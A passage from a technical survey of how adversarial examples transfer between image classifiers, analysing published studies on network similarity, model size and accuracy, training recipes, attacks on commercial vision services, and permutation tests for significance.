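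The base architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, was the most important feature, followed by the first layer and then the input resolution. The type of normalization (how the network rescales values between layers) was fourth, followed by whether the network reduces its resolution in stages, and the activation function. Depth-wise and group convolutions, which require less computation than standard convolutions, contributed little.

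Shuffling gives a reliable ranking only if the features vary independently, and here they often occur together. All ten networks labelled as transformers combine layer normalization with the GELU activation function, while ConvNeXt-T is the only one of the 39 labelled as convolutional that does. The model can therefore use the base architecture, the normalization or the activation to make almost the same distinction. When one is shuffled, the other two still provide much of the same information, which can make each feature seem less important than it is.

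ConvNeXt-T uses convolution without the features that usually go with it, and it was grouped with transformers. This suggests that the first layer, normalization and activation together can matter more than convolution. But one network is weak evidence, and ConvNeXt also has other features taken from Swin that could explain the grouping.

Some of the labels are also debatable. The list puts PiT-S under transformers and PiT-B under hybrids, although they are two sizes of the same design. "Architecture search" describes how a network was found rather than how it works, so a searched convolutional network counts as having a different base architecture from an ordinary one. Input resolution may also rank high because of resizing.

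### Architecture and training recipe

To compare the effects of training and architecture on how much networks differ, Hwang and colleagues measured SAT among differently trained copies of ResNet-50 and among differently trained copies of ViT-S. They trained 21 ResNet-50s and 16 ViT-Ss from different random starting weights. Another 28 ResNet-50s and nine ViT-Ss differed in settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. They also collected 22 ResNet-50s and seven ViT-Ss made with different training recipes, including self-supervised learning and various ways of altering the training images. Two of these ResNet-50s were trained with a billion-scale collection of unlabelled images.

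| What differs | ResNet-50: SAT | Converted (%) | ViT-S: SAT | Converted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 | 69 | 4.21 | 67 |
| Training settings | 4.05 | 57 | 4.22 | 68 |
| Training recipe | 3.27 | 26 | 3.44 | 31 |

The average for the 69 networks is lower than all of these, at 2.73, or 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture makes networks differ more than training does.

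Training matters more in these results than this conclusion suggests. For ResNet-50, changing the recipe lowers the score by 0.96, from 4.23 to 3.27, and switching to the 69 different networks lowers it by only another 0.54. For ViT-S, the two drops are about equal (0.77 and 0.71). The 69 networks also differ in their training, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, so the second drop isn't due to architecture alone. But the recipe comparison includes unusual methods that they excluded from the 69, such as distillation and extra data, so it probably overstates how much ordinary recipes matter.

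The 69 networks may include at least one trained on extra data, although such networks were meant to be excluded. In ARES-Bench, ViT-S falls within the accuracy band only when pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The list of 69 has a separate entry for DeiT-S, a version of ViT-S with an improved training recipe, so its ordinary ViT-S was probably pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, because no adversarially trained ImageNet network was accurate enough to include among the 69. Five ResNet-18s with different forms of adversarial training had an average SAT score of 3.15, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 23%. This is close to the score for ResNet-50s trained with different recipes, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. SAT relies on attacks nearly always fooling the network they were made for,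 and adversarial training makes that less likely, so a low score can reflect weak attacks rather than differences between the networks.

### Agreement between attacks

To check whether the groups depended on the choice of attack, Hwang and colleagues repeated the measurement on eight of the networks with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. The scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from PGD. Scores from MI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and a low-frequency version of PGD agreed with them about as well. For Patch-Fool, an attack designed for transformers, they used ViT-S as the only source and the other 68 networks as targets, and the correlation was 0.91.

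A high correlation means that pairs rank in nearly the same order under each attack, even if one attack has much higher fooling rates than another. That is enough for clustering, which depends on relative similarity. But eight networks form only 28 pairs, and three of the eight (Swin-T, CoaT-Lite-Small and a Twins network) belong to cluster 2. The three pairs among them probably score high with any attack, which raises the correlation. The test therefore supports the broad divisions better than the boundaries between neighbouring clusters. It also doesn't cover single-step FGSM, whose transfer rates differ greatly from those of iterative attacks.

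SAT also had a strong positive relationship with how often an attack made both networks in a pair give the same wrong label. This extends the 2016 finding that two ResNets agreed on wrong labels more often than networks from different families did.

### Similarity and the gain from combining networks

If SAT measures a real difference between networks, dissimilar networks should also make different mistakes on ordinary images, and combining them should correct more errors. Hwang and colleagues tested this by averaging the raw outputs of two networks and computing

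error reduction = 1 − (error of the combination / mean error of its members)

Across all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between SAT and error reduction was −0.32, so combining similar networks tended to reduce error less. The correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in error reduction (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

The clusters gave the same result. The table shows the average error reduction, in per cent, for combinations of two and five networks.

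| Networks combined | All from one cluster | Each from a different cluster | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.13 | 7.84 | 7.78 |
| 5 | 12.58 | 14.11 | 14.01 |

Choosing networks from different clusters is barely better than choosing at random because, with clusters of these sizes, two random networks come from different clusters about 90% of the time. The gains are also small in absolute terms. If two networks each have an error rate of 19%, an error reduction of 7.13% brings the combined rate to 17.65%, and a reduction of 7.84% brings it to 17.51%.

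This is still useful evidence for the clusters, because measuring the gain involved no adversarial images. Combinations based on these clusters also did better than combinations based on clusters formed from the 13 design features, so transfer seems to capture some differences between networks that those features miss.

### What averaging hides

SAT cannot show which networks are strong sources or vulnerable targets, because it averages the two directions of each pair. In Mahmood and colleagues' seven-network table, images made on ResNet-50 fooled BiT-50 55.3% of the time, and images made on BiT-50 fooled ResNet-50 24.7% of the time. The average is 40%, so this pair would have the same score as two networks that each fool the other 40% of the time.

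Hwang and colleagues propose a shortcut for placing a new network in the clusters, which gives an idea of how much information the averaging discards. They attack only the new network and test the resulting images on the 69 existing ones. With 5,000 images and 50 steps, this takes 250,000 gradient passes, compared with 17.25 million to regenerate the images for all the existing networks. The shortcut placed two test networks, a retrained ResNeXt-50 and a distilled DeiT-S, in the same clusters as their closest relatives.

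The one-way scores correlated with the full scores at 0.82, partly because the full score averages the one-way rate with the rate in the other direction. If the two directions vary equally, and we ignore the logarithm, the correlation between them is 2 × 0.82² − 1 = 0.34. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that how well A's attacks fool B is a fairly weak predictor of how well B's attacks fool A. An attacker choosing a source model would therefore need the rate for each direction separately.

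The accuracy band has a similar drawback. It makes the clusters easier to interpret but leaves only four percentage points in which to look for an effect of accuracy. It also excludes many networks found in other matrices. The VGGs and DenseNets in ARES-Bench have accuracies below 79%, and ConvNeXts larger than ConvNeXt-T exceed 83%. The clusters therefore can't show whether attacks made on VGGs also transfer well to newer networks, or whether large ConvNeXts still behave like Swins.

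### Other ways of grouping networks

Most later work has started from named families or other measures of similarity. Awad and colleagues chose eight source models from the DenseNet, EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and ViT families, with and without adversarial training, partly to compare transfer within and between families. This design can measure how much a known family affects transfer, but it can't reveal an unexpected group such as ConvNeXt and Swin.

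*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, for linear models, transfer is directly related to the similarity of the two models. The paper studies the Rashomon set, the models that perform almost as well as the best one, which resembles a collection of networks with similar accuracy. It tests the relationship between transfer and similarity on neural networks by attacking the best one with FGSM and searching the set for the model that does best on the altered data. As the attack became stronger, the chosen model agreed with the attacked one on fewer unaltered examples.

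That test measures similarity by the share of matching predictions. Hwang and colleagues argue that this measure is less informative for recent ImageNet networks because their predictions are so similar. They also used eight networks to compare SAT with two measures based on decision boundaries. Only SAT showed a clear relation between dissimilarity and the gain from combining two networks, though this comparison again had just 28 pairs.

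For testing a network before release, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends using more than two source networks, with at least one very similar to the tested network and at least one dissimilar. It measures similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the networks' internal activations and runs from 0 to 1. It suggests a CKA above about 0.55 for the similar networks and below about 0.35 for the dissimilar ones. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 when compared with each other, so these limits select only the two ends of the usual range. The advice depends on CKA predicting transfer well, which *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests directly.

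## Statistical links with accuracy, depth and parameter count

SAT combines the two directions of transfer, and the 69 networks it compares are about equally accurate. Studying how accuracy and size affect transfer requires data that separate sources from targets. Such data can show whether accurate or large networks make better sources, and whether they are easier targets.

A "large" model can mean one with many layers or one with many parameters (trained weights). PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the catalogue of torchvision's models, lists 138.4 million parameters for VGG-16 and 8.0 million for DenseNet-121, even though DenseNet-121 has more than seven times as many layers. A result about depth may therefore not hold for parameter count.

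### Many sources against one VGG-19

The best-known early result on sources comes from *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues. They attacked a range of ImageNet networks with FGSM and I-FGSM at a budget of 15 brightness levels and tested the resulting images on a VGG-19. They excluded the other VGGs as sources to keep architectural similarity from affecting the comparison. When they plotted the sources by error rate and parameter count, accurate networks with few parameters were stronger sources than networks with high error rates or many parameters.

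Adversarial examples generated with 100 steps of I-FGSM fooled VGG-19 on 56.5% of images when the source model was DenseNet-121 (8.0 million parameters), 49.1% when it was ResNet-34 (21.8 million) and 42.9% when it was ResNet-152 (60.2 million). ResNet-152, the largest of the three, had the lowest transfer rate even though it is the most accurate by about four percentage points.

Results from a single target show only which sources work well against it. Wu and colleagues note that other targets gave the same result, but some of their figures differ. ResNet-152 was a weaker source than ResNet-34 against VGG-13 (47.7% versus 53.8%) but slightly stronger against DenseNet-121 (52.5% versus 51.5%). In a separate test, ResNet-101 was weaker than ResNet-18 against two VGGs but stronger against DenseNet-161 (43.2% versus 35.8%). The disadvantage of large ResNets may therefore be partly specific to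 VGG targets.

The gap between ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 as source models also depends on the attack. When Wu and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step, attacks built on ResNet-34 fooled VGG-19 on 74.5% of images, and attacks built on ResNet-152 fooled it on 72.6%. The gap shrank from 6.2 points to 1.9.

Their experiments on smaller datasets give some support to both halves of the claim. On handwritten digits, adversarial examples made on a network with no hidden layers fooled deeper networks about 63% of the time, while those made on a network with eight hidden layers fooled shallower ones about 30% of the time. On CIFAR-10, examples made on LeNet, an old and small network with 76.9% accuracy, fooled ResNet-20 29.0% of the time, compared with 72.0% for those made on a DenseNet with 94.2% accuracy. However, the two networks differ in much more than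 accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also published a full table for six ImageNet networks. The averages below were calculated for this report from the table's I-FGSM rates and exclude attacks between networks in the same family. The parameter counts and accuracies come from PyTorch.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Rate at which its attacks fool other families (%) | Rate at which other families' attacks fool it (%) |
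|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 69.8 | 48.7 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 77.4 | 42.9 | 31.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 | 74.4 | 57.8 | 32.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.7 | 77.1 | 55.7 | 26.0 |
| VGG-13 | 133.1 | 71.6 | 16.3 | 53.6 |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 | 73.4 | 16.8 | 51.4 |

The larger network is the harder target in all three families. As a source, it is weaker among the ResNets and DenseNets and marginally stronger among the VGGs. The larger network is also the harder target in three more pairs from the seven-network table of Mahmood and colleagues. If size and everything that goes with it had no effect, the probability of the larger network being the harder target in all six pairs would be 1 in 64.

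The VGGs are by far the weakest sources in Wu and colleagues' results, although they were the strongest in Su and colleagues' 18-network matrix. Wu and colleagues used VGGs with batch normalization and a perturbation budget about a fifth as large, and either difference could have contributed to the reversal.

### Attacks on commercial services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested adversarial transfer to four commercial image-recognition services whose design and training data are secret: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They trained 20 source models, each on about 500 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. Eighteen were ResNets, one for every combination of three depths (18, 34 and 50 layers), three training sets (plain, randomly altered or adversarial images) and two starting points (random weights or weights pretrained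 on all of ImageNet). The other two were a VGG-16 and an Inception-v3.

Nine attacks on 20 sources gave 180 settings, each with 200 adversarial images, for a total of 36,000. Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that classify faces as male or female, a task that Google's service does not offer.

The services return several labels, each with a confidence score, and their vocabularies do not match ImageNet's. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand which of each service's labels fit each class. They counted an attack as successful if the service returned no fitting label above a confidence threshold.

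They then fitted a regression to the results for the 18 ResNets. It treats the misclassification rate in each setting as a sum of separate contributions:

rate = service + pretraining + training set + attack + depth + error

Factors were added to the regression in stages, with R² measuring the share of the variation it explained. For objects, the service alone gave an R² of 0.645. Adding pretraining and training set raised it to 0.656, and adding the choice of attack raised it to 0.899. Adding depth left it at 0.899, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 were each within 0.2 percentage points of ResNet-18. For faces, depth added about 0.02 to R², and ResNet-50 was about two percentage points weaker than ResNet-18.

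In two further experiments, sources of intermediate depth did best. Against a VGG-16 that Mao and colleagues ran themselves, ResNet-34 was a better source than both ResNet-18 (p = 0.028) and ResNet-50 (p = 0.035). Against the four services, VGG-16 beat VGG-11 by 7.8 points, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 points of VGG-11. Mao and colleagues conclude that a source can be too shallow or too deep.

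The VGG result is weak evidence that transfer depends on depth. If transfer rose and fell smoothly with depth, VGG-13 or VGG-19 should have shared some of VGG-16's advantage, but neither did. The comparison used only one trained network at each depth, so VGG-16's advantage may be due to chance in that training run. Testing the same network with nine attacks on four services gives a more precise estimate of its transfer rate, but doesn't show whether another VGG-16 would transfer as well.

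Pretraining made the source models roughly 5% more accurate, but its effect on the misclassification rate varied by task. It lowered the rate by 1.8 points for objects and raised it by 1.9 points for female faces and 1.3 points for male faces.

The effect of combining factors also differed between objects and male faces. For a ResNet-18 on objects, pretraining alone changed the rate by −1.4 points and randomly altering the training images alone changed it by +1.4. The regression adds another −1.4 when both are used, so the combined effect is −1.4 + 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.4 points. For male faces, the corresponding terms are +1.6, +1.1 and +2.7, which add up to +5.4. Mao and colleagues advise choosing a source model by trial and error.

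The study covers only four target services. They had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but their average misclassification rates for objects were 6.4% for Aliyun, 7.1% for AWS, 19.3% for Baidu and 23.2% for Google. The hand-made label lists may account for some of that spread, and Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the services.

### Size and accuracy of targets in recent work

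Awad and colleagues published the accuracy of each target under attack, so large and small targets can be compared directly. The table below covers their eight targets without adversarial training, each attacked from four small networks that also lacked it. The fooling rates were calculated for this report as the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over the four sources. Using the relative drop excludes images the target already misclassified, assuming that an attack never corrects a mistake.

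| Target | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| DenseNet-201 | 20.2 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.4 | 72.8 | 66.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 60.7 |
| NASNet-Large | 88.9 | 80.6 | 56.6 |
| ResNet-RS-152 | 86.8 | 80.6 | 56.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 43.0 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 119.0 | 84.4 | 38.9 |

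A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Calculated from this table, the rank correlation of fooling rate is −0.92 with accuracy and −0.90 with parameter count, so larger and more accurate targets were harder to fool. Without sources from the target's own family, the correlations are −0.90 with accuracy and −0.76 with parameter count.

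Accuracy and parameter count have a rank correlation of 0.85 in this table, so eight targets are too few to determine which of them matters. ViT-B/16 has about as many parameters as ResNet-RS-152 and NASNet-Large but is much harder to fool. That could be due to its higher accuracy or to its architecture, since ViTs were also unusually hard targets in the ARES-Bench heatmap. The four sources have between 3.5 and 8.1 million parameters, too narrow a range to show how size affects source strength.

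*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more general law for model size:

error rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

Each doubling of the parameter count lowers the error rate by about four points, averaged across random changes, geometric masks, added objects, corrupted photographs and artistic renderings. None of these uses gradients from a source network, so the result describes resistance to altered images in general. It is consistent with large networks being harder transfer targets, but does not test this.

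### Predicting transfer from internal similarity

One can infer little about how a network processes an image from its accuracy and size. Klause and Bunzel (2025) tried to predict transfer from centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure of internal similarity introduced above. Their paper, *Exploring the Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, is the conference version of *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*.

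To compute CKA for two layers, researchers run the same n images through both networks and record each layer's activations. For each layer, they build an n × n table in which the entry for images i and j is high if the two images produce similar activations. They centre each table by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average. If K and L are the centred tables, then

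CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The two layers can have different numbers of units because the tables compare images with images. When each layer has one unit, the simplest version of CKA equals the squared correlation between the two units' activations. A correlation of 0.5 gives a CKA of 0.25, and a correlation of −1 gives a CKA of 1, because reversing the sign of every activation in one layer leaves the relations between the images unchanged.

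Klause and Bunzel compared 20 convolutional networks from torchvision. Similarity ranged from 0.32, between VGG-11 with batch normalization and DenseNet-201, to 0.57, between SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks for phones. These scores include comparisons between early layers of one network and late layers of the other. A second score, which compares only layers at roughly the same relative depth, ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and separated the VGGs and ResNets more clearly, but it predicted transfer no better than the first.

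The researchers ran 14 attacks, counting targeted and untargeted versions separately, and found no consistent correlation between similarity and transfer. They then trained a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no splits, to predict the transfer rate from the similarity of the two networks and the number of layers in each. They trained it on 80% of the results and tested it on the rest. The table shows the share of predictions within one percentage point of the true transfer rate.

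| Attacks | Untargeted (%) | Targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (no gradients) | 73.7 | 96.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.1 | 91.4 |
| FGSM | 3.3 | 27.6 |
| All white-box | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| All attacks | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The tree predicted rates well for only a few kinds of attack. For untargeted FGSM, its squared error was more than twice the error from always predicting the average rate. Klause and Bunzel could not identify what made the black-box and Carlini–Wagner rates predictable. Those rates vary little, with a standard deviation of about three points, but across all attacks with low variation, the tree was right only about a third of the time.

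The random split of the data may explain part of the tree's success. Twenty networks form 380 ordered pairs, and each network is the target in 19 of them. A random split puts about 15 of those 19 in the training set. Most of the networks have different numbers of layers, so the layer count can identify the target, and the tree can predict that target's usual rate. This would work well for the black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks, whose rates differed by at most ten points between sources. Holding out every pair that involves a given network would test whether the tree can predict transfer for a new network, which is what a designer would need.

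#### Were complex networks more vulnerable?

Klause and Bunzel also report that complex networks were more vulnerable to transferred attacks. RegNetX-32GF, the most accurate of the 20 networks, had the highest transfer rate as a target for all 14 attacks, averaging 87.3%. SqueezeNet had the lowest average, at 68.0%. The order was roughly reversed for sources. AlexNet was the strongest source for eight attacks, and RegNetX-32GF was the weakest for eight.

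The finding on targets contradicts the tables of Wu, Mahmood and Awad and their colleagues, and there are reasons to doubt it. Klause and Bunzel do not define their success rate, and some of their figures are odd. Carlini–Wagner images transferred 92% to 93% of the time and untargeted PGD images only 46%, whereas Su and colleagues found that Carlini–Wagner images transferred worst. Targeted PGD had a higher rate than untargeted PGD (75% against 46%), although targeted attacks usually transfer less. Klause and Bunzel also give a range of 75% to 92% for untargeted PGD in their text, which is impossible if the average is 46%.

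Most of this would make sense if the transfer figures gave the share of images on which the target kept its original label. PGD would then be the strongest attack and Carlini–Wagner among the weakest, and large, accurate networks would be the hardest targets, as in the other tables. This is only a guess, and it would not explain the inconsistent range for PGD. Until someone checks the figures against the code, they are poor evidence that complex networks are easier to fool.

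### Trends that reverse within families

Whatever the rates measure, correlations across the 20 networks can be misleading. The rank correlation of a target's average rate, calculated here with PyTorch's figures, is 0.92 with accuracy and −0.17 with parameter count. Parameter count therefore seems almost unrelated to the rate, or slightly negatively related. For networks with two sets of PyTorch weights, the accuracy correlation uses the older set; the newer set gives 0.91.

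Within each family, the opposite is true:

| Series, from smallest to largest | Average rate as targets (%) |
|---|---|
| VGG-11, 16, 19 | 76.1, 76.4, 77.6 |
| VGG-11, 16, 19 with batch normalization | 75.5, 77.4, 78.5 |
| ResNet-18, 50, 101, 152 | 79.1, 83.3, 85.9, 86.7 |
| DenseNet-121, 169, 201 | 82.7, 85.0, 85.2 |
| RegNetX-400MF, 800MF, 1.6GF, 32GF | 80.2, 80.7, 83.3, 87.3 |

Within each of the five series, the rate rises with every increase in size. This pattern is not visible in the overall correlation because the six VGGs have the most parameters and fairly low rates. The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Adding or removing a few VGGs would change the overall correlation considerably without changing any network's response to attack.

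Family also correlates with release year. In the table from Awad and colleagues, the three hardest targets (EfficientNetV2-L, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-RS-152) are the three newest designs, from 2020 and 2021. Newer networks tend to be more accurate and often come with better training recipes, so differences in training may explain a trend with accuracy.

Comparing networks within a family removes differences between families, but accuracy usually still rises with size, as it does in all five series above. Torchvision's two sets of weights offer a way to separate accuracy from size. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters with either set, but its accuracy is 76.1% with the older weights and 80.9% with the newer ones. Testing both sets as sources and targets would show whether transfer changes when accuracy rises and size does not. The training recipe also changes, so the test would not fully isolate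 accuracy.

### A significance test for a matrix

A matrix of 48 models has 48 × 47 = 2,256 ordered pairs, which can make weak trends look certain. If the pairs were independent, any correlation above about 0.04 in absolute value would be significant at the 5% level. But they aren't independent, because each target's accuracy appears in 47 cells, all affected by that target's other characteristics. There are only 48 accuracies, one per model, and with 48 independent values the cutoff is about 0.28.

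Suppose the correlation between fooling rate and target accuracy across all cells is 0.1, and differences between column averages account for a quarter of the variation in the cells. The correlation between accuracy and the column averages is then 0.1 / √0.25 = 0.2. The first correlation is far above its significance cutoff of 0.04, but the second is below its cutoff of 0.28. Both describe the same trend, but only the second test uses the correct sample size, which is the number of models.

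Shuffling the model labels avoids the problem:

1. Compute the statistic, such as the rank correlation between column averages and parameter counts.
2. Reassign the parameter counts to the models at random, and leave the matrix unchanged.
3. Compute the statistic again, and repeat this several thousand times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with a statistic at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the p-value.

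Each shuffle keeps the rows and columns intact, so the dependence between cells is the same in the real and shuffled data. To test a measure defined on pairs of networks, such as CKA, researchers should shuffle the networks in the CKA table, moving each network's row and column together.

In the six-network table from Wu and colleagues, the rank correlation between parameter count and source strength is −0.89. An exact permutation test gives p = 0.033, because 24 of the 720 possible orders produce a correlation at least as far from zero. The correlation comes largely from the two VGGs, which have the most parameters and the lowest transfer rates, so it is limited evidence that large networks in general are weak sources.

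We can remove the effect of family by shuffling parameter counts only within each family. Three families of two networks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements. The larger network is the weaker source in two of the three families, and four of the eight arrangements give a result at least that strong, so p = 0.5 and the apparent effect of size is no longer distinguishable from chance.

For the eight targets from Awad and colleagues, the unrestricted test gives p = 0.005 for parameter count. These targets cannot be tested within families because hardly any of them have a close relative in the table.

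Studies of small collections can also miss real effects. Fenaux and colleagues used ten defended CIFAR-10 networks as sources and found that the correlation between their white-box robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that a source's robustness is not a significant factor. But with ten networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

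The five series from Klause and Bunzel are large enough for a test within families. There are 3! × 3! × 4! × 3! × 4! = 124,416 ways to arrange the sizes within the series, and only one puts every series in increasing order, so chance is very unlikely to explain the pattern. The test cannot show whether size or accuracy produced the pattern, because both rise together in every series. It would also give the same p-value if the published rates measured resistance instead of vulnerability.

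## Networks trained for the comparison, with and without adversarial training

Most of the matrices so far use networks from a model zoo, where each design comes with its own training recipe. For example, vision transformers are usually trained on heavily distorted images, while older ResNets are not. If the transformers are harder to fool, the cause could be either the design or the recipe. Researchers can separate the two effects by training all the networks themselves in the same way.

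In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 ImageNet architectures for comparison, with and without adversarial training. The whole project took about 20 GPU-years.

Their tests also show that the training recipe can make a large difference. Training a MobileNetV3 with AdamW instead of SGD (two methods of updating a network's weights) raised its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6% and the share of images on which it withstood white-box PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%. The same switch made ResNets and RegNets less robust in most cases.

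### Forty-nine architectures under one recipe

The collection has 37 convolutional networks, ten transformers and two MLP-Mixers. All of them were trained for 100 epochs with the same random crops, flips and colour changes and the same learning-rate schedule.

Tang and colleagues' recipe still differs between networks in the optimizer only. They used SGD for the convolutional networks and AdamW for the rest, because transformers fail to train with SGD. The shared recipe also doesn't suit every design equally well. With it, ResNet-50 reached 76.3% accuracy but ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7%, compared with 75.1% under a recipe made for transformers. Aligning the training therefore makes the networks more comparable in how they were trained, but it can widen the gap in their accuracy.

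To test transfer, Tang and colleagues attacked each network with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and tried the resulting images on all the others, which gives 2,352 ordered pairs. They sorted most of the networks into three groups: ordinary convolutional networks, lightweight convolutional networks such as MobileNets, and a group of ViTs, DeiTs and MLP-Mixers. In most cases, attacks transferred better within a group than between groups. The pattern was almost the same at budgets of 2/255 and 0.5/255.

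Transfer therefore varies with architecture even when the training is nearly the same. The difference in optimiser could explain part of the gap between the convolutional networks and the third group, but not the gap between ordinary and lightweight convolutional networks, because these were all trained with SGD.

In RobustART, Swin and ViTAE, a transformer with some convolutional features, did not fit the three groups. Attacks made on other families fooled them less often than they fooled the other transformers, and attacks made on them transferred better to every other family. In ARES-Bench, the plain ViTs were the hardest targets and the ConvNeXts the strongest sources. RobustART has no ConvNeXt and uses a single-step attack, while ARES-Bench uses 20 steps with momentum, so the two heatmaps differ in more than how their networks were trained.

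#### Model size

Tang and colleagues report how model size affects robustness to attacks on the network itself, not to transferred attacks. In most families, larger networks were more robust. This did not hold consistently for the lightweight families, and larger EfficientNets were less robust, possibly because they take larger images. Size and accuracy alone don't determine robustness. A wide ResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same parameter count and accuracy, but the ResNet withstood white-box PGD at 0.5/255 on 36.6% of images and RepVGG-B3 on 23.7%.

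In a second, better-controlled test of size, Tang and colleagues trained three supernets, large networks whose smaller parts also work as classifiers, and drew 200 parts at random from each. Larger parts were more robust in the two ResNet supernets but not in the MobileNetV3 one. When only the input size varied, larger inputs made the parts less robust. All the parts of a supernet come from one training run, so these differences are not due to the training recipe.

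Nobody has published the equivalent analysis for transfer, although the heatmap contains the data for it. The heatmap includes five ResNets and five RegNets that differ in size but were trained the same way. Comparing them would show whether larger networks are still harder targets when the training is the same.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training changes the recipe deliberately. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights w to reduce its loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst altered version of each image:

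minimise over w: the average of max L(f(x + δ; w), y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε

At each update, adversarial training attacks the current network, usually with a few steps of PGD, to find a damaging change δ to the image. It then trains the network on the altered image with its correct label. The budget ε determines how robust the network becomes.

This usually costs accuracy. In Tang and colleagues' tests, adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8% and ViT-B/16's from 66.6% to 60.1%.

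### Slightly robust sources

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, studied how a source network's robustness affects whether targeted attacks transfer, which they rarely do from ordinary networks. Their sources were published ResNet-50s adversarially trained with different budgets. The budget limits the size of the change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 spread evenly over a 224×224-pixel image changes each value by about 0.07 brightness levels. A network trained with this budget is only slightly robust.

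The attack used 1,000 validation images, one from each class, and aimed to make networks give each image a randomly assigned wrong label. It ran for 300 steps with momentum, random image transformations and smoothed gradients, and could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. The table shows the percentage of attacked images to which ordinary networks gave the assigned label. The first column of results is an average over eight convolutional target networks. The CLIP network learned to match pictures with captions and was never trained on ImageNet's labels.

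| Loss used in the attack | Source's training budget | Eight convolutional networks | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 (ordinary) | 12.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 53.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 61.2 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| Logit | 0 (ordinary) | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Logit | 0.1 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Logit | 1 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, while the logit loss raises the source's raw score for the chosen label. With either loss, the slightly robust source did better than the ordinary one on every target in the table. It also improved untargeted attacks on convolutional networks.

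*Everywhere Attack* (2025) found the same advantage with even less robust sources, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of only 0.01. Their targeted images transferred much better than those from ordinary networks. With the logit loss, Swin classified 13.1% of the ResNet-18 images and 23.2% of the ResNet-50 images as the attacker's target class.

#### Where source strength peaks

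With the logit loss, attacks transferred best to convolutional networks when the source was adversarially trained with a budget of about 0.1, and less well at larger budgets. Transformers were easiest to fool with somewhat more robust sources. With cross-entropy, however, the source trained with a budget of 1 was better on average than the one trained with 0.1, so the best budget depends on the attack as well as the target.

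A second measurement by Springer and colleagues covers ten training budgets. They altered one image until the source's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to a second image, then measured how similar other networks' responses to the two images were at the same layer. Similarity was highest at a budget of 0.1 for seven of the eight convolutional networks, and between 0.25 and 1 for ViT, CLIP and two other transformer-based networks. For VGG-16, similarity was 0.333 with the ordinary source, 0.528 at a budget of 0.1, and 0.333 again at a budget of 5.

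Springer and colleagues also attacked five networks adversarially trained with a budget of 3. Adversarial images made with the ordinary ResNet-50 did not transfer to them, and the success rate rose substantially as the source became more robust. An attacker should therefore choose a more robust source when expecting a defended target than when expecting an ordinary one.

The attack may have shifted the peak. *The Scissors Effect* reports that random resizing hurts transfer from robust sources, and Springer and colleagues' attack included random image transformations. That would lower transfer from the most robust sources in particular.

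A peak could also reconcile some results that seem to conflict. In *RobustBlack*, ordinary sources fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 far more often than robust ones did, as one would expect if the robust networks were well past the peak. The same peak might explain why Fenaux and colleagues found no clear correlation between a source's robustness and transfer. A correlation coefficient measures a steady rise or fall, so it can be close to zero if source strength rises and then falls.

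### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks in every combination

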